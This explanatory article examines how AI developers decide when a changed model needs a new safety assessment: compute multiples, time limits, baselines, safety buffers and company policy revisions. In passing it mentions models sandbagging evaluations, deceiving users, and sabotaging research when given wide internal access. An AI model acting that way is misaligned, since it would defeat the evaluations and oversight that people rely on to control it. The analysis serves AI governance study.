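# Drift thresholds that trigger extra review of AI models, and the problem of updating baselines

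## Baselines, drift and the decision to review a model again

A review trigger, or drift threshold, is the amount or kind of change in an AI model that requires its developer to assess the model's safety again. The developer measures this change, called drift, by comparing the changed model with an earlier one, the baseline model. If the drift stays below the trigger, the developer relies on its existing assessment. Otherwise, it carries out a full assessment, meaning every risk evaluation that its safety policy or the law requires.

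Rules on when to review a model again mostly concern the largest general-purpose models, which developers test for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or automate cyberattacks. Companies wrote most of these rules for themselves. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an AI safety non-profit, counted twelve companies with a published safety policy, nine of which set out when or how often they evaluate their models. California has since passed a law, and the European Union has published a code of practice.

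### Why developers do not repeat every evaluation

A developer could avoid having to decide when to review a model again by repeating every evaluation after every change, but this would take too many resources to be practical. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The least demanding method it describes is to compare a new model's scores on benchmarks (standardised tests) with those of a model the developer has already evaluated, which is mostly automatic and takes days. A more demanding method is to check whether the model removes a particular obstacle that experts think holds attackers back, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings need following up. The most realistic method is to simulate a large part of an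 attack, for instance by giving biology novices a series of laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing their success. The Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and suggests running them periodically, since they may not be feasible for every model.

A full assessment also involves much more than running tests. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company followed until February 2026, staff had to map the most likely routes to catastrophic misuse and test versions of the model without the safety training that could hide its abilities. They also had to allow for what a realistic attacker could add, forecast how the results might change before the next round, and report all of this to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. It had previously required a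 round every three months but dropped that requirement because teams were putting frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough tests and better methods.

A model can become more capable than its assessment showed, even if its weights, the numbers produced by training, stay the same. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes the weights. Other changes don't, such as a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), access to tools such as web search, or more inference compute (the computing power the model uses while it works on an answer). METR lists fine-tuning, prompting, tools and inference compute among the things that affect how capable a model is. People outside the company also find better ways to use a model once it is public, and the Forum warns that an ability out of reach at launch may be within reach months later. OpenAI, in a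 passage that METR reproduces, treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Drift can begin before release. Some developers are experimenting with a method in which they test a snapshot of the model from late in training, then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within acceptable bounds. The Forum says that these techniques are not yet reliable and that developers make cautious estimates of how much a model might change between snapshots.

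For these reasons, many developers first run a cheap, mostly automated screening test and reserve the full assessment for models that the test flags. A false alarm takes up some weeks of expert time, while a miss could put a dangerous model into public use. The Forum notes that developers may deliberately send too many models for further assessment rather than too few.

### Inputs, capability and behaviour

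Drift in inputs is a difference in what went into a model, mainly the computing power (compute) used to train it and the months of fine-tuning since. Developers can measure these without running dangerous-capability tests. Because better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of compute, Anthropic's 2025 policy used effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. A model has *K* times the effective compute of its baseline if its improvement on the relevant tasks equals what the developer would expect from training the baseline with *K* times as much compute. If a company triples the compute and its new methods double what each calculation achieves, effective compute rises sixfold. Although effective compute is a measure of inputs, the developer has to measure performance to calculate it. Anthropic had no such measure for fine-tuning, prompting and tools,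 so it counted those in calendar months.

Inputs such as compute are an uncertain guide to how dangerous a model is. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum points out that a compute threshold may miss small models with harmful abilities and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless models to review. It concludes that compute is at best a first filter.

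Capability drift is a difference in what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. Developers usually measure it by benchmark scores, which relate more directly to risk than compute does. But a benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score nearly full marks, and existing tests may miss a new kind of ability altogether. The Forum gives the example of a model that scores below the leading models on general benchmarks but can handle a new type of input or output that makes it more useful in a biology laboratory. It thinks such a model could warrant a thorough assessment, whereas a commercially valuable feature like a longer context window might need none.

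Behavioural drift is a change in how often a model does something unwanted that it is able to do, such as deceiving a user or complying with a dangerous request. Researchers call these tendencies propensities, and under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers them alongside capabilities when it analyses a model's risks. A short round of fine-tuning to make a chatbot more agreeable might use little compute and leave its benchmark scores unchanged, but make it more likely to comply with a harmful request. Behaviour can also distort measurements of capability, because a model that refuses the questions or deliberately underperforms (sandbagging) gets a low score that is a poor measure of its ability. None of the company triggers that METR quoted in December 2025 refers to behaviour; they depend on compute, elapsed time, performance or the conditions of use.

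### Review triggers and capability thresholds

A review trigger is an amount of change in a model that prompts the developer to look at it again, while a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed beforehand, that calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That definition does not refer to the previous model. Company documents often use "threshold" for both ideas, but the distinction is an old one in this field. When Anthropic described its first policy for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, it listed the if-then rules about dangerous abilities separately from regular testing as compute grows.

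Suppose a single biology exam could measure the danger, with a capability threshold at 80 points and a review trigger at a gain of 10 points over the baseline. If a new model scores 50 and its baseline scored 30, the developer must review it, and will probably find it well short of dangerous. Another model that scores 81 has crossed the threshold, but if its baseline scored 78, it has drifted by only three points, too little to trigger a review.

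Real abilities do not reduce to one score, but developers face the same problem. The Forum says a modest gain over an evaluated model may be acceptable without deeper testing when both models are far from any threshold, because even a large measurement error would not bring the new model close. This reasoning fails near a threshold, where a small benchmark gain could be meaningful progress towards a dangerous ability. Many developers may also commit in advance to a fuller assessment after a certain jump in performance or a certain time, however distant the threshold seems, in case the benchmarks miss a new ability.

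When a model reaches a review trigger, the developer must produce evidence but does not automatically have to add safeguards. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards if the full assessment showed that the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds. Otherwise, it had to treat the model as having crossed them.

### The safety buffer

Developers assess models at intervals, and their capabilities can grow between assessments, so developers need an alert level below the capability threshold. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. Anthropic's first policy (2023) already required evaluations to detect warning signs before a model needed stronger safeguards.

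Let *T* be the capability threshold and *A* the alert level, so that the buffer is *T* − *A*. Let *g* be the most that ability could grow before the next assessment is complete and any new safeguards are in place, and *e* the amount by which the tests may understate ability. A model that scores just under *A* sets off no alert, but its true level could be nearly *A* + *e*, and it could reach nearly *A* + *e* + *g* by the time the assessment and safeguards are complete. The alert comes in time only if *A* + *e* + *g* is no greater than *T*, so the buffer must be at least *e* + *g*. On the imaginary exam, where ability could grow by 15 points and the tests could understate it by 5, the alert level can be no higher than 60. At that level, the model that went from 78 to 81 would have come from a line already under scrutiny.

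Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built its policy around such alerts. It calls a capability threshold a critical capability level, and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold" to flag when a model may be nearing one. If an alert came before the safeguards were ready, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* had the company put deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise early-warning tests. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that recent model reached the alert threshold for cyber abilities but not the critical level.

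It is hard to know *g* and *e*. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but in October 2024 the company replaced that figure with informal forecasts, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. It also let its safety officer restrict further training when a model was just below a threshold, which in effect allows less drift as the buffer shrinks. The company also left headroom for improvements by other people, who might fine-tune the model through Anthropic's products or steal it and develop it further.

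### The choice of baseline and the rival rules

Measured drift depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. A developer replaces a rolling baseline with every new version it releases, replaces a last-assessed baseline only when a model has had a full assessment, and never replaces a fixed baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy used a last-assessed baseline. With a rolling baseline, a series of small changes, each below the trigger, can add up to a large one without triggering a review.

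Developers and regulators disagree about what should trigger a review. One option is to measure inputs. In 2025, Anthropic required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anyone with access to the figures can check whether the company has followed such a rule, but the rule is useful only if the inputs are a fair guide to the risk.

Other developers rely on judgement. Google DeepMind, in the version of its policy that METR quotes, reassesses a later version of a model if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Anthropic also moved towards judgement in 2026, and its current policy requires a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. People can respond to changes that a formula was not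 designed to detect, but here they work for the company that wants to release the model. Anthropic's 2025 policy combined the two approaches by letting its safety officer order a full assessment even when the numerical thresholds did not call for one.

A third approach is to accept a new model if it is no more capable than one that has already passed review, or if it is similarly capable and will have the same safeguards. The reviewed model can be another developer's. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its own model is below a capability threshold if it scores lower on the relevant public benchmarks than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. Similarly, the EU's code of practice can allow lighter treatment of a model that resembles a "safe reference model", whose risk assessment has already been accepted. This approach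 depends on the two models being alike in the respects that matter for the risk.

A reviewer can also approve changes before they are made. The developer describes the modifications it expects to make and the tests each must pass, and once the reviewer approves this plan, changes that stay within it need no new review. This suits routine updates that a developer can specify in advance, but it offers little help with abilities that nobody expected.

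## Review after a set multiple of compute or a set time

Between September 2023 and June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the South Korean internet company NAVER each wrote rules for testing their models again whenever compute or performance grew by a set multiple. All but OpenAI also planned to test again after a set number of months.

A numerical threshold is useful mainly because the company chooses it before knowing which models it will apply to. Once a model is ready for release, the people deciding whether it has changed enough to need testing also know what a month's delay would cost. If the rule requires review of any "material" change, they can persuade themselves that this one isn't material. It is much harder to deny that a fivefold increase in compute exceeds a fourfold threshold. Staff can also see a review coming because they know roughly how much compute the next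 training run will use, and checking whether a review is due requires only automated test scores and a calendar.

A compute multiple also triggers reviews more often when progress speeds up, without any change to the rule. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, a fourfold rise takes less than five months. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also considered a future in which AI speeds up its own development and growth reaches about 1,000-fold a year. A fourfold rise would then take ten or eleven weeks, and a company that relied on six-monthly reviews could have a 30-fold increase between them.

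The full assessment that follows a numerical trigger still depends on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic said that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had come to require "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". But the trigger does stop a company from using the same kind of judgement to avoid doing the assessment.

### Anthropic's fourfold and six-month triggers

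Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, contains the most detailed numerical rule. Its screening test was whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. A model met this test if automated tests in areas relevant to the risks showed at least a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of other improvements had built up, such as fine-tuning or better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in steps and use tools).

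Suppose Anthropic trained a new model with twice the compute of the last one it had assessed, using methods 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute would be 2 × 2.5 = 5 times as high, so the model would need a full assessment. If the methods were only 1.5 times as efficient, effective compute would be three times as high, and Anthropic could release the model without further testing unless six months of other improvements had built up. The rule also covered existing models, so a model with unchanged weights could come up for review because people had found better ways to use it.

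The safety officer could order a full assessment of the threefold model, but the policy had no provision for excusing the fivefold one. The policy did let the officer or the chief executive interpret any unintentionally ambiguous wording, and the company still had to decide how to measure "fourfold".

### Converting a test score into a multiple of compute

Multiplying compute by the gain from better methods gives only an expected figure. To find the actual figure, the company needed a way to convert test scores into multiples of compute. It described effective compute as a metric based on scaling trends, meaning the fairly regular way performance improves as developers use more compute.

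To find such a trend, a developer can train several models by the same method with different amounts of compute, give them all the same tests and fit a curve to the scores. In the simplest case, each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, *m*. If the baseline model scores *S*₀ and the new model scores *S*, the rise in effective compute, *K*, is

*K* = 2^((*S* − *S*₀)/*m*)

If each doubling of compute adds 5 points, a model that scores 50 against a baseline of 40 has gained the equivalent of two doublings. Its effective compute has risen fourfold, however much compute the developer actually used, so it reaches the trigger. A score of 48 would correspond to a threefold rise and fall short. Real trends usually flatten as scores approach full marks, and the developer then has to read the multiple off a curve.

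The result is sensitive to the slope of the trend. If each doubling added 6 points instead of 5, the same ten-point gain would represent only 3.2 times the effective compute, and the model would not trigger a review. A developer that has trained only a few comparable models may have trouble telling these slopes apart, so its estimate of effective compute is easier to dispute than the threshold in its policy.

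Anthropic planned to use a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. Combining them can hide a large gain in one area. Suppose a model's coding hasn't improved, but its biology has improved by as much as an eightfold rise in compute (three doublings) would predict. With equal weights, the average is one and a half doublings, or about 2.8 times the effective compute. This is below the trigger, even though biology alone is well above it.

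Anthropic also defined effective compute for pretrained models, which have been through the first and largest stage of training but not the fine-tuning that follows. Two products built on the same pretrained model would therefore have the same effective compute, so improvements made after pretraining counted only towards the six-month limit. The company acknowledged these difficulties, calling the measurement of effective compute an "open research question" and saying that it might replace the concept with something similar.

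### The twofold, fourfold and sixfold rules

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, already had the fourfold trigger but allowed only three months between rounds of testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

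NAVER's framework of June 2024 had a similar trigger but based it on performance. For frontier AI, its term for the most capable systems, NAVER set an evaluation every three months "or when performance increases by 6x", and added that developers could estimate performance from the compute used in training. It had no evaluation cycle for systems below the frontier. Scores on most tests cannot rise sixfold, since a model at 20% would have to reach 120%, so in practice the rule depended on compute. METR quotes the company's justification for using compute, which was that AI systems usually perform better as they get bigger. Unlike the other three, NAVER did not adjust for better algorithms, so a model that improved through better methods alone might not have reached the trigger. The baseline was also unclear, as Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global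 Market with Safe AI* described the increase only as "compared to before", which could refer to the last assessment or the last version.

The figures behind Anthropic's 35-fold estimate give an idea of how often each rule would have led to a review. Anthropic assumed that the compute used to train leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year and that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, for a combined factor of 11.8 a year. (A further factor of three, for improvements after pretraining, brings the total to 35.) The last column of the table shows how long it takes to reach each multiple at the combined rate of 11.8 times a year.

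| Policy | Multiple | Time limit | Months to reach the multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | 4× effective compute | 3 months | 6.7 |
| OpenAI, beta version (December 2023) | more than 2× effective compute | none | 3.4 |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 (May 2024) | 6× effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning | 8.7 |
| NAVER, first version (June 2024) | 6× performance | 3 months | 8.7 |
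| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | 4× effective compute | 6 months | 6.7 |

In every policy that had a time limit, that limit would usually have triggered a review before the compute multiple did. At the average rate of progress, Google DeepMind's three-month limit would have led to slightly more frequent reviews than OpenAI's twofold rule, even though Google DeepMind's multiple was sixfold. The multiple mattered more when a company launched a new generation of models, which could bring several doublings of compute at once.

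These companies explained why they needed a trigger, but said little about why the compute multiple should be two, four or six. Anthropic lengthened its review interval from three months to six to allow more thorough testing, but did not show in its 2025 policy how it arrived at a multiple of four. The numbers are best understood as rough compromises between the burden of testing and the danger of testing too late.

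### Why the interval must be smaller than the buffer

The size of the trigger also determines how early the tests have to raise an alert. The additive rule for safety buffers given earlier has an equivalent in multiples. Suppose a company sets its alert level so that reaching the capability threshold takes six times as much effective compute, the buffer Anthropic originally planned, and a model passes by scoring just below the alert level. If the company tests again after a fourfold rise in compute, the next model will have at most two-thirds of the compute needed to reach the threshold, and the tests should raise the alert in time. If the company waits for an eightfold rise, the next model could have a third more compute than the threshold requires before anyone tests it.

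A sixfold buffer with a fourfold interval leaves a margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. This margin has to cover everything the fourfold figure leaves out, including improvements after pretraining. Anthropic informally estimates that these improvements multiply effective compute by three a year, which is about 1.3 times in three months and 1.7 times in six. The effective compute of a model that stayed just below both triggers could therefore have grown up to 5.3 times under the three-month rule, which is within the sixfold buffer, and up to 6.9 times under the six-month rule, which exceeds it.

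Anthropic withdrew its commitment to a sixfold buffer in the same revision that extended the interval between tests to six months, so it didn't break its own rule. But the arithmetic shows that the buffer and the interval depended on each other. A company that doubles the time between tests needs earlier alerts, and Anthropic had just concluded that it could not say with confidence how early they should be.

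Even the original figures left little margin. A full assessment took about a month, and at 35 times a year, a month of progress adds another factor of 1.3, which would raise the worst case from 5.3 to about 7. The old buffer was big enough only if the company stopped improving the model during testing. The first policy did have another source of margin, because Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it could reach the relevant abilities with additional work costing less than 1% as much as its training, using the best techniques known at the time. This covered existing cheap ways to improve the model, but not new ones that people might discover before the next round.

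A smaller multiple allows a smaller buffer but requires more testing. With OpenAI's twofold trigger, the tests could raise an alert when a model was a little over one doubling away from the threshold, so fewer harmless models would set off the alert. While effective compute grows a thousandfold, a company would need about ten rounds of testing with a twofold trigger, five with a fourfold one and four with a sixfold one. If each round takes a month, the twofold rule would take up nearly a third of the evaluation team's time at the growth rate used in the table, compared with about 15% for the fourfold rule.

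This approach assumes that dangerous abilities grow steadily with compute. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it said that improvements were fairly smooth at the time, which was one reason it thought the lack of a precise buffer posed little risk. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Even a twofold trigger could miss an ability that appeared suddenly, after less than one doubling of compute.

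### How Anthropic applied the rule

The same review, published in October 2024, is the best public record of how a numerical trigger worked in practice. Anthropic disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its teams get more out of the model and so produce better results. At a growth rate of 35 times a year, effective compute would rise by about 3% in three days, so the delay hardly mattered. But anyone who knew the dates of the two rounds of evaluations could have found the breach, and the company could not have described it as compliance.

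In the review, Anthropic also admitted two more serious problems. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step, and so may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In one area of risk, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer that its policy called for, and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It could have met the deadline exactly and still had both problems, because a numerical trigger can ensure that testing happens on time but not that people do it well.

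Anthropic's response also shows that a number fixed in advance is hard to argue with only while the policy containing it stays the same. The company clarified how to count the interval, which had been ambiguous, and doubled it to six months. There is a reasonable case for the longer interval, since a rushed test can be worse than a late one, but Anthropic chose the new deadline itself after missing the old one.

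The rule did not require a full assessment of Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025. In an addendum to the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the new model met neither condition for being notably more capable than Opus 4, which it had fully assessed before releasing it in May 2025. Although the policy therefore required no further testing, the company still ran some of its dangerous-capability tests and kept the new model under the stronger safeguards it had introduced for Opus 4.

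The two releases were less than three months apart, so Opus 4.1 would probably have been within the older three-month limit as well. Outsiders could roughly check this from the release dates, but they would have needed Anthropic's own test scores and scaling trends to check the fourfold condition. The rule worked as intended, sparing evaluators a full round for a modest update. Anthropic still chose to run tests that the rule did not require, which shows that it did not regard the rule as enough by itself.

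### Which rules still stand

By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and NAVER had dropped the multiples of compute from their policies, and Google DeepMind had dropped its own by September 2025. OpenAI's second framework, of April 2025, applies to models with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, and to smaller updates that unexpectedly increase a model's abilities. METR quotes both this framework and DeepMind's September 2025 version, and neither gives a multiple of compute.

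Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, when it switched to publishing risk reports and using judgement to decide when a new model needs its own analysis. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety policies with any statements the companies had made about the changes. It found that Anthropic's announcement gave the new schedule of a risk report every three to six months but did not mention the trigger's removal, which readers could discover only by comparing the old and new policies.

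The omission was part of a wider pattern. Zhu identified 60 significant changes to triggers and thresholds in revisions that came with some kind of explanation. In 18% of cases the explanation did not mention the change, and in another 42% it named the general subject without making clear what had changed. These percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the classification and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. But his account of the fourfold trigger rests on a direct comparison of the texts. It also suggests that numerical triggers have an advantage unrelated to testing, since their removal is easy to prove by comparing versions.

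NAVER was more open about dropping its sixfold rule in July 2026. Its new framework assesses services as well as the models behind them, because NAVER no longer thinks assessing a model's safety alone is enough. Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper, reported that the company had replaced a single standard centred on performance with one that also considers context, use and impact. Under these criteria, a sixfold increase in a model's power would not automatically trigger a new assessment, but putting an unchanged model into a more sensitive service might.

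Some numerical rules remain. Anthropic's three-to-six-month schedule still sets a time limit, but for reports on risk across its models rather than tests of each one. Magic, a start-up that develops coding models, uses a fixed score. According to METR, it promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy once its models exceeded 50% on a public coding benchmark, and Zhu lists no later version of that policy. The score does not depend on an earlier model, so Magic has no baseline to update, but the trigger can operate only once. The EU uses a compute threshold, one-third of the original model's training compute, to help decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider.

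## Review when the developer judges the change to be significant

A company that drops its compute multiple must still decide whether a new model differs enough from an earlier one to need another assessment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI now decide this under policies that use words such as "significantly" and "material" without defining them numerically.

### The case for judgement

Multiples of compute track risk poorly, partly because many important changes happen after training. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. By February 2026, they could browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and the company says each of these abilities brought new risks. Developers provide much of this capability by connecting a model to tools, which a compute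 multiple does not measure.

Suppose a developer is considering two updates. The first is a new model with five times the effective compute of the old one, but it has improved mainly at translation and school mathematics. The second has the same weights as a model the company has already assessed, but it will now run experiments and edit the company's code for days at a time without anyone approving each step. A rule based on a fourfold increase in effective compute would require a full assessment of the first model but not the second. An expert would probably worry more about the second, because it would have the opportunity to sabotage the company's research. Experts can also consider together signs of risk that would each be too weak to justify a review. A small gain in biology, a new ability to interpret laboratory images and a slightly greater willingness to answer harmful questions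 might together make a model much more useful to an attacker.

Tests chosen in advance also go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic decided not to have its board approve evaluations beforehand, because its most accurate tests were changing too often and older ones could miss new risks or flag danger too early. A review trigger that depends on particular test scores has the same weakness.

These arguments support using judgement, but they don't show that it should replace a numerical threshold. Under Anthropic's old rule, judgement could only add reviews. The current policies also let developers use it to decide against a review, and most of the criticism is about this.

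### Anthropic's triggers since February 2026

Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the company's public models, the ways they could cause a catastrophe and the safeguards in place. It also explains whether the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research and "high-stakes misalignment", the danger that an AI system with wide access inside an important organisation could commit sabotage. The policy does not define "significantly" or list the tests the analysis must include. In this respect it requires less than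 the fourfold rule, which triggered a full assessment.

Anthropic applies a different rule, based on risk instead of capability, to models it uses only internally. If it determines that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all the models it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when the company makes this determination, not when staff start using the model, so the deadline doesn't limit how long the company takes to decide. Anthropic has less discretion over models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, since its Risk Reports must always cover these. Each report must also consider whether decisions to deploy high-risk internal models since the previous report still seem reasonable.

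The policy has also changed which earlier models serve as the baseline for a public release. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to analyse any new model that was significantly more capable than those "covered in the most recent Risk Report". The current version also counts models analysed elsewhere, such as in a system card. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers a model that scores 50 on some scale, and Anthropic then releases a model that scores 60, with its own risk analysis. A later model that scores 68 has gained 18 points under the old wording but only 8 under the new. The change is arguably reasonable, since the company has already examined the 60-point model and repeating the work might add little. But the baseline now moves whenever the company publishes a relevant analysis of a more capable model, and the policy sets no minimum standard for how thorough that analysis must be.

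Readers could easily have missed a similar change to the rule for internal models. Zhu compared versions 3.0 and 3.1, which took effect less than six weeks apart, and found five material changes. One changed which models Anthropic compares an internal model against when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover it. Neither the changelog nor the company's version history mentioned this change, although the company's marked-up copy of the policy showed it.

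### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's triggers

Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the company first releases a new frontier model to outside users. The company may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers.

Under the current wording, a later version of the model needs another full assessment only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The September 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, contained only the first condition.

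This makes sense for a model that is far from dangerous, but the rule is harder to apply near a capability threshold. On the imaginary biology exam, a rise from 78 to 81 takes the model past the threshold and invalidates the justification, but the rule applies only if Google also considers three points a material increase. A sensible reviewer would consider it material because the model was already so close to the threshold, though one who read the rule more literally might not.

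When a round of post-training ends, Google compares the model with the last fully assessed version. Staff look at where the model came from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its scores on general benchmarks. Because the baseline is the last fully assessed version, small gains can add up until they count as material. The company may also run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model remains below the levels of concern. These tests are optional, so a decision could rest on general benchmarks alone.

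Google also has discretion over its alert thresholds. It can test more often or adjust the thresholds if rapid progress has made the safety buffer too small. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff conclude that its abilities are still far from the critical level, they can update the threshold. This avoids repeated false alarms, but it means an alert can lead the company to change the threshold for the next one. The company acknowledges its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

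OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is the latest numbered version in Zhu's September 2026 collection, although the company added a companion document in May 2026. The framework covers smaller updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains, so the company's forecast in effect becomes part of the baseline. A 10-point gain might qualify if staff had predicted no gain, while a 20-point gain they had fully predicted might not. This makes some sense, because a surprise shows that the company understands the model less well than it thought. But an expected gain can be dangerous too, and OpenAI would then have to rely on its other trigger, which requires it to recognise that the model could plausibly reach a capability threshold.

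Zhu highlights a footnote in which OpenAI states that certain derived models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original was below its "High" capability threshold. The footnote applies to distillation (training a model to imitate another, usually larger one), fine-tuning and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save computing power). The presumption is fairly safe for quantisation, which rarely makes a model more capable. But developers often fine-tune a model to improve it, and in those cases OpenAI depends on staff to recognise exceptions. OpenAI's published list of twelve changes to the framework does not mention the footnote.

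### What outsiders can check

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a separate risk analysis only when it decides that the change is significant. If it releases a model without one, readers may be unable to tell whether staff judged the change insignificant or never considered the question. Under the old rule, the company at least told readers what it had decided about Claude Opus 4.1 and by what standard.

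*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. On the criterion for how often a company tests its models, Anthropic's rule scored 100% and NAVER's scored 90%, though both companies have since replaced those rules. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this criterion.

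Stelling and colleagues argue that discretionary phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments. Senior managers hold most of this discretion. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer make the final decisions, and OpenAI's leaders can decide without involving the company's safety advisory group. Google DeepMind's policy once named three internal councils, but in September 2025 the company replaced their names with "appropriate governance function".

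A company with a low grade may still be careful, because Stelling and colleagues studied published commitments, and a company with vague ones may have strict private rules. They also graded whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, so NAVER's 90% doesn't show that testing every three months works better than testing when experts see a need. They accept that flexibility may be appropriate while companies are still learning how to manage these risks. It becomes a problem when governments and the public rely on the same documents to hold companies to account.

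Anthropic has some checks on its own judgement. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures. This review does not cover outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had considered whether a model was significantly more capable, but not that Anthropic had reached the right answer.

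Outside experts must examine the reasoning in a Risk Report only in certain cases, such as when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, can also request a review.

### How companies have revised their commitments

Companies can also change the terms of their policies. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company had to disclose, or what followed from a result. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section.

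That figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. If those are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also classed a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, and still leaving out the added commitments, the share is 70%.

OpenAI weakened 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it materially changed in its second framework, and Anthropic weakened 56 of 60 in version 3.0. But Google DeepMind weakened six and strengthened ten in version 3.1.

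Several revisions removed numbers. Google DeepMind once defined one of its capability thresholds partly by AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with substantial acceleration "from historical rates" and said it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had required its models to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, but replaced this in June 2026 with general criteria for acceptable risk. These figures set standards for danger or release rather than triggering reviews, but both companies moved from numbers to judgement, as Anthropic and NAVER did when they dropped their multiples.

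Companies gave some explanation for eight of the twelve revisions, but xAI gave none for its four. In those eight, companies failed to identify 64% of 392 material changes. They omitted 30%, and for another 34% they mentioned only the general subject or did not make clear what had changed. They failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings, mainly because they described weakenings more vaguely. They omitted the two at similar rates (33% and 30%).

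Zhu's figures for weakening are more reliable than his figures for disclosure. He used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for every independent check. On a sample of 50 commitments, codes from two other Claude models closely matched his final codes on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger. The agreement score was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On whether the company had announced the change, the score was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

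When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that companies left out altogether fell from 53% to 30%. The overall share that they failed to identify fell only from 67% to 64%, so it depends less on how the coders classified the disputed cases. Models from one family may still share the same mistakes, and the company that makes these models is one of those under study.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

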